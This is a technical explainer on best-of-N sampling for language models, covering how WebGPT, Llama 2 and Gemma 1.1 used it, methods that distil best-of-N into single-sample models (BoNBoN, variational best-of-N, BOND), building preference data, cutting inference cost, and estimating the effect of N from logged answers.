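A company that uses best-of-64 in its product generates 64 answers to each question and shows the user one. Developers can avoid generating these extra answers for users by using best-of-N only during training, to produce better examples for a model that then answers with a single sample. The developers of WebGPT, Llama 2 and Gemma 1.1 described how they used best-of-N. Their accounts date from 2021 to 2024, so current practice may differ.

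### WebGPT and Llama 2

Nakano and colleagues compared WebGPT's best-of-64 answers with answers that people had written using the same browsing tool. Judges preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. In a second test, contractors who had not seen the detailed grading criteria compared WebGPT's answers, with citations removed, to the highest-voted Reddit answers and preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. The researchers consider the first comparison more meaningful, partly because the contractors may have been able to tell WebGPT's answers from Reddit's by their style.

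Both figures compare the model's answers with answers written by people, so only the 68% preference for best-of-64 over the same model without selection isolates the effect of selection. Nakano and colleagues also applied best-of-N to the version trained by reinforcement learning, but the combination gave little benefit over best-of-N alone. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from.

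They also studied whether to use a fixed amount of compute on a larger model or on more samples, this time with a separate reward model instead of human judges. Sampling more than one answer was usually an efficient use of compute, but only up to a point. The efficient combinations included best-of-4 for the 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for the 13-billion model and best-of-64 for the 175-billion model. If the compute per sample is proportional to model size, the largest of these systems uses about 3,700 times as much compute per question as the smallest.

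Meta used best-of-N to produce training data for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the developers sampled several answers to each prompt from the 70-billion-parameter model, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned both that model and the smaller ones on the selected answers. They also used ordinary reinforcement learning. *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes an open-source training framework that includes a similar routine for fine-tuning on the highest-scoring sample.

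The Llama 2 developers found that the best sampling temperature changed during training, and concluded that they had to readjust it as the model changed. A higher temperature makes answers more varied, which helps selection, but it eventually lowers their average quality. For a model already trained with reinforcement learning, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3.

To check for reward over-optimisation, they also scored the models with a more general reward model trained on open-source data, and saw no sign that the two measures were diverging. In human comparisons with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, the 70-billion-parameter chat model won 36% and tied 31.5%, a win rate of about 52% if ties count as half.

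This result reflects all of the model's training, including pretraining, human-written examples, best-of-N data and reinforcement learning. Measuring the contribution of best-of-N would require a second model trained the same way but without the selected samples, and records of deployed systems seldom include one. These records are also a biased sample, since a developer who tries best-of-N and abandons it has less reason to write about it.

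### Imitating best-of-N with a single sample

Fine-tuning on best-of-N winners trains a model to imitate the best-of-N distribution. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it would reproduce that distribution exactly, so one sample from it would be as good, on average, as the best of N from the reference model. In practice, Gui and colleagues found that this fine-tuning improved only marginally on the reference model. The method uses data inefficiently because it discards every response except the winner.

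Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the N responses. For each prompt, it compares how strongly the new model and the reference model favour the best response over the worst:

log[π(best)/π(worst)] − log[π_ref(best)/π_ref(worst)]

If the new model matched best-of-N exactly, the average of this quantity would be

(N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

This follows from the best-of-N density ratio, whose logarithm is (N − 1) log F plus a constant. The average of log F is −1/N for the best of N draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for the worst. Subtracting the second average from the first and multiplying by N − 1 gives the formula. At N = 8 the value is about 18.15, and the training loss is the squared distance from it. Because N determines this value, the loss has no regularisation strength to tune.

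A model trained on this loss alone can reach the right gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. To prevent this, BoNBoN adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best response, weighted so that the two losses contribute about equally.

The researchers tested BoNBoN with N = 8 on dialogue and summarisation, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their dialogue examples come from three models, one trained with BoNBoN and two with standard preference-training methods, and each had a win rate of about 85% against the reference model. The theoretical maximum for best-of-8 is 88.9%. At similar win rates, some models trained by the standard methods wrote responses nearly twice as long as BoNBoN's. Training with both of BoNBoN's losses worked better than training with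 either alone.

The same reward model ranked the training responses and judged the results, so the experiment measures how well BoNBoN imitates that model's selections, not whether people prefer its answers. The BoNBoN model also retains the reference model's limits. When asked whether the world is flat or round, it first said the world is flat to a great extent, then said that scientists no longer accept this.

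### Variational best-of-N and BOND

Two other methods start from a measure of distance between the new model and the best-of-N distribution. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_N), which averages over the new model's own responses. When ties are negligible, this amounts to maximising

(N − 1) × average of log F − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

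This is the usual reinforcement-learning objective with the logarithm of a response's quantile as the reward. This reward mainly penalises bad responses, because moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises it as much as moving from the median to the top.

N is only a number in this formula, so training for N = 100 takes no more samples than training for N = 10. The added computation comes from estimating F. Before training, Amini and colleagues sample responses to each prompt from the reference model and count how many score below a given reward. In one test, 32 samples per prompt took 10 minutes on a single GPU and gave results competitive with those from larger samples.

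Large values of N magnify errors in this estimate. With N = 100 and 200 samples, the estimated log density ratio for a response at the 99th percentile has a standard error of about 0.7 nats, enough to double or halve the ratio. Amini and colleagues used these settings for summarisation and fitted a smooth curve to the estimates.

The summarisation test in "Variational Best-of-N Alignment" used a separate, larger reward model as the judge. Variational best-of-N clearly beat reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and did about as well at higher temperatures. BoNBoN was competitive only at the two lower temperatures. Actual best-of-100 sampling did better than every trained model.

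BoNBoN also did poorly in a second experiment, in which GPT-2 wrote film reviews and a classifier rewarded positive ones. Amini and colleagues varied the strength of each training method and identified the models with the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Of these models, 50% were trained with variational best-of-N, 42% with DPO, and 4% each with BoNBoN and ordinary reinforcement learning. Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN results may therefore depend on the task or the implementation.

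Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a method from Google DeepMind, combine both directions of the KL divergence:

(1 − β) × KL(π_N ‖ π) + β × KL(π ‖ π_N)

Here β sets the balance between the two terms. Minimising the first is equivalent to fine-tuning on best-of-N winners and penalises the model for missing responses that best-of-N would return. The second is the objective of variational best-of-N, which penalises responses that best-of-N would rarely return. On a summarisation task with N = 8, β = 0.5 kept both divergences low and raised the reward quantiles about as much as the second term alone, and more than the first term alone.

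BOND also avoids large values of N by repeating a small one. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 policy gives best-of-4, so six rounds of perfect imitation would give best-of-64. The model imitates best-of-2 from an "anchor", a copy of itself that slowly follows it during training. In the practical version, called J-BOND, each training step uses three responses per prompt:

1. Draw two responses from the anchor and one from the current model.
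2. Fine-tune on the better of the two anchor responses.
3. Penalise the current model's response by log 16 (about 2.77) if it scores below both anchor responses, and otherwise give it zero.
4. Move the anchor's weights a small step towards the model's.

The penalty of log 16 gives a median response the correct average reward. Such a response scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is a quarter of −log 16, or log 0.5. The approximation is worse at the extremes. At the 1st percentile, the average penalty is 2.7 instead of the ideal 4.6.

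On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning with any of four regularisation strengths. Sessa and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose N in advance. However, the KL divergence keeps growing as training continues, so the developer must choose when to stop. Stopping too late carries the same risk of over-optimisation as choosing too large an N.

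Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 beat Mistral 7B in safety and instruction following. The two models differ in much more than their use of best-of-N, so this comparison is weaker evidence about J-BOND than the controlled experiment on Gemma 7B is.

### Building preference data

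Developers also use best-of-N to make the comparisons that train reward models. They draw N responses, take the best as the preferred response, and pair it with either the worst or one chosen at random from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what a reward model learns from such pairs and how N affects it.

Their cleanest result assumes that the rejected response is a fresh draw from the reference model. With unlimited data, the reward model learns the logarithm of the best-of-N density ratio, which ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. When ties are negligible, the difference in learned reward between two responses is (N − 1) times the difference in log F. For responses at the 80th and 40th percentiles, this margin is 0.69 at N = 2 and 10.4 at N = 16. A larger margin makes it easier to learn the right order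 from few examples.

A large N has the drawback that the pairs cover fewer kinds of comparison. If the best response is paired with a random one of the others, both come from the bottom half of the ranking only when all N draws do. This happens in one pair in four at N = 2 and one in 65,536 at N = 16. At N = 16, the reward model's training data therefore contain almost no evidence about how to rank two responses from the bottom half. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity, since direct comparisons link fewer responses.

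They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generation is the bottleneck. In a test on UltraFeedback prompts, a reward model trained on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The N = 16 dataset needed a quarter as many labelled pairs but twice as many generated responses (32,768 against 16,384). With enough data, the smaller N matched the larger N's accuracy but did not exceed it. In a synthetic experiment, the smaller N did exceed it, with an accuracy gap of up to 10% between N = 2 and N = 8.

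A large N saves labelling effort only if annotators can quickly pick the best response from the whole set, which is more plausible for images than for long answers. If they compare responses two at a time, a knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues' formula gives four, which is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs would then require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed at N = 2.

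The choice of responses to sample from also matters. On a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues found that including more low-scoring responses improved the reward model, while including more high-scoring ones made it substantially worse. The reward model there needs to distinguish harmful answers from acceptable ones, and a set of mostly excellent responses has few examples near that boundary. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, so the effect on a language model trained with it is still unknown.

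### Reducing the cost of each answer

Running all N generations in parallel shortens the wait for a best-of-N answer, but the same hardware still serves only about 1/N as many users. Training a model to imitate best-of-N takes compute once, and the trained model then generates only one answer per question. If training takes as much compute as generating ten million answers, the trained model uses less compute in total than best-of-64 after about 159,000 questions.

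Selecting block by block reduces the amount of text generated. For a 100-token answer, choosing among four continuations in each of five blocks has about the same bound on drift as best-of-64, but it generates 400 tokens instead of 6,400 and calls the scorer 20 times instead of 64. The bound, from Beirami and colleagues, grows with the number of blocks, so a 500-token answer with the same block length could drift by up to 15.9 nats. The scorer also has to judge unfinished text.

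Early rejection requires this too, but less often. Suppose a system writes the first 100 tokens of 64 candidates, scores them, and continues only the best 16 until each has 500 tokens. It generates 12,800 tokens, 60% fewer than the 32,000 needed to complete all 64. If the early scores are good, the candidate that would have won among all 64 is usually one of the 16. If the early scores carry no information, the result is equivalent to best-of-16, even though the system has generated enough tokens for 25.6 full answers.

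Choosing N separately for each prompt allows a system to draw more samples where they help most. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with 90% of samples correct, and the other half are hard, with 10% correct. With a perfect checker, drawing eight samples on every prompt gives an accuracy of 78%. Drawing two on easy prompts and 14 on hard ones keeps the average at eight and raises accuracy to 88%. To do this, the system has to know in advance which prompts are hard. The gain is smaller with an imperfect checker, because hard prompts produce more wrong answers that the checker might accept.

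A system that draws one sample at a time can stop early without knowing how hard the prompt is. In the same example, stopping at the first correct answer or after eight draws gives the same 78% accuracy with an average of 3.4 draws.

With graded scores, the best rule is to stop once the expected improvement from another draw falls below the minimum that justifies drawing again. This is threshold sampling, with that minimum determining the threshold. Suppose a designer considers another draw worthwhile if it raises the win rate by at least half a percentage point. The system should then accept the first response above the 90th percentile, which takes ten draws on average and wins 95% of the time. Under the same criterion, the best fixed N is 13, which wins 92.9% of the time. The usual drawbacks of threshold sampling remain, and drawing one response at a time also makes users wait longer.

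### Estimating the effect of N from logged answers

A developer who already runs a single-sample system may want to know whether best-of-N would improve it. In the setting of *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, an October 2026 paper, the developer has one logged answer per prompt, with feedback on its quality, and can draw more answers without feedback. The method estimates the quality of best-of-N in two steps:

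1. Simulate best-of-N on the extra answers and average a model's predictions of the winners' quality.
2. For each logged answer, multiply the error in its predicted quality by its best-of-N density ratio, estimated from its rank, and add the average of these products to the estimate.

For example, if the model predicts a quality of 0.6 for an answer, the user's feedback is 1, and best-of-N would make the answer three times as likely, the correction is 3 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.2. On average, these corrections remove the bias in the predictions, even when the prediction model is poor.

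The researchers tested this on GSM8K, with 3,973 logged prompts and 512 stored responses to each. Predictions alone gave biased estimates, and from N = 4 upwards their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Weighting the logged feedback without predictions avoided this bias, but at N = 256 its intervals were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as those of the method that combined the two. The combined method needs feedback on only 3,973 responses, but the experiment used about two million generated responses.

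Large values of N remain hard to evaluate. At N = 256, few logged answers resemble the ones best-of-N would return, so the 3,973 prompts provide only about as much information as 25 would. At this N, the combined method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the language model and scorer.

These errors affect the choice of N. With Qwen3.5-4B and the older OpenAssistant reward model, the best choice was N = 1, and best-of-256 lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Picking the N with the highest estimated quality led to a harmful choice in 73% of repeated trials. The cautious rule, which raises N only when the lower confidence bound shows an improvement, reduced this to 14%, still well above the 5% limit that the theory gives for large samples.

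Using the cautious rule with the weighting method reduced harmful choices further, to 1%, but also missed real improvements. With the same language model and the better Skywork reward model, best-of-256 raised accuracy by 3.1 points. The cautious rule raised it by 2.2 points with the combined method and by only 0.4 with weighting alone.
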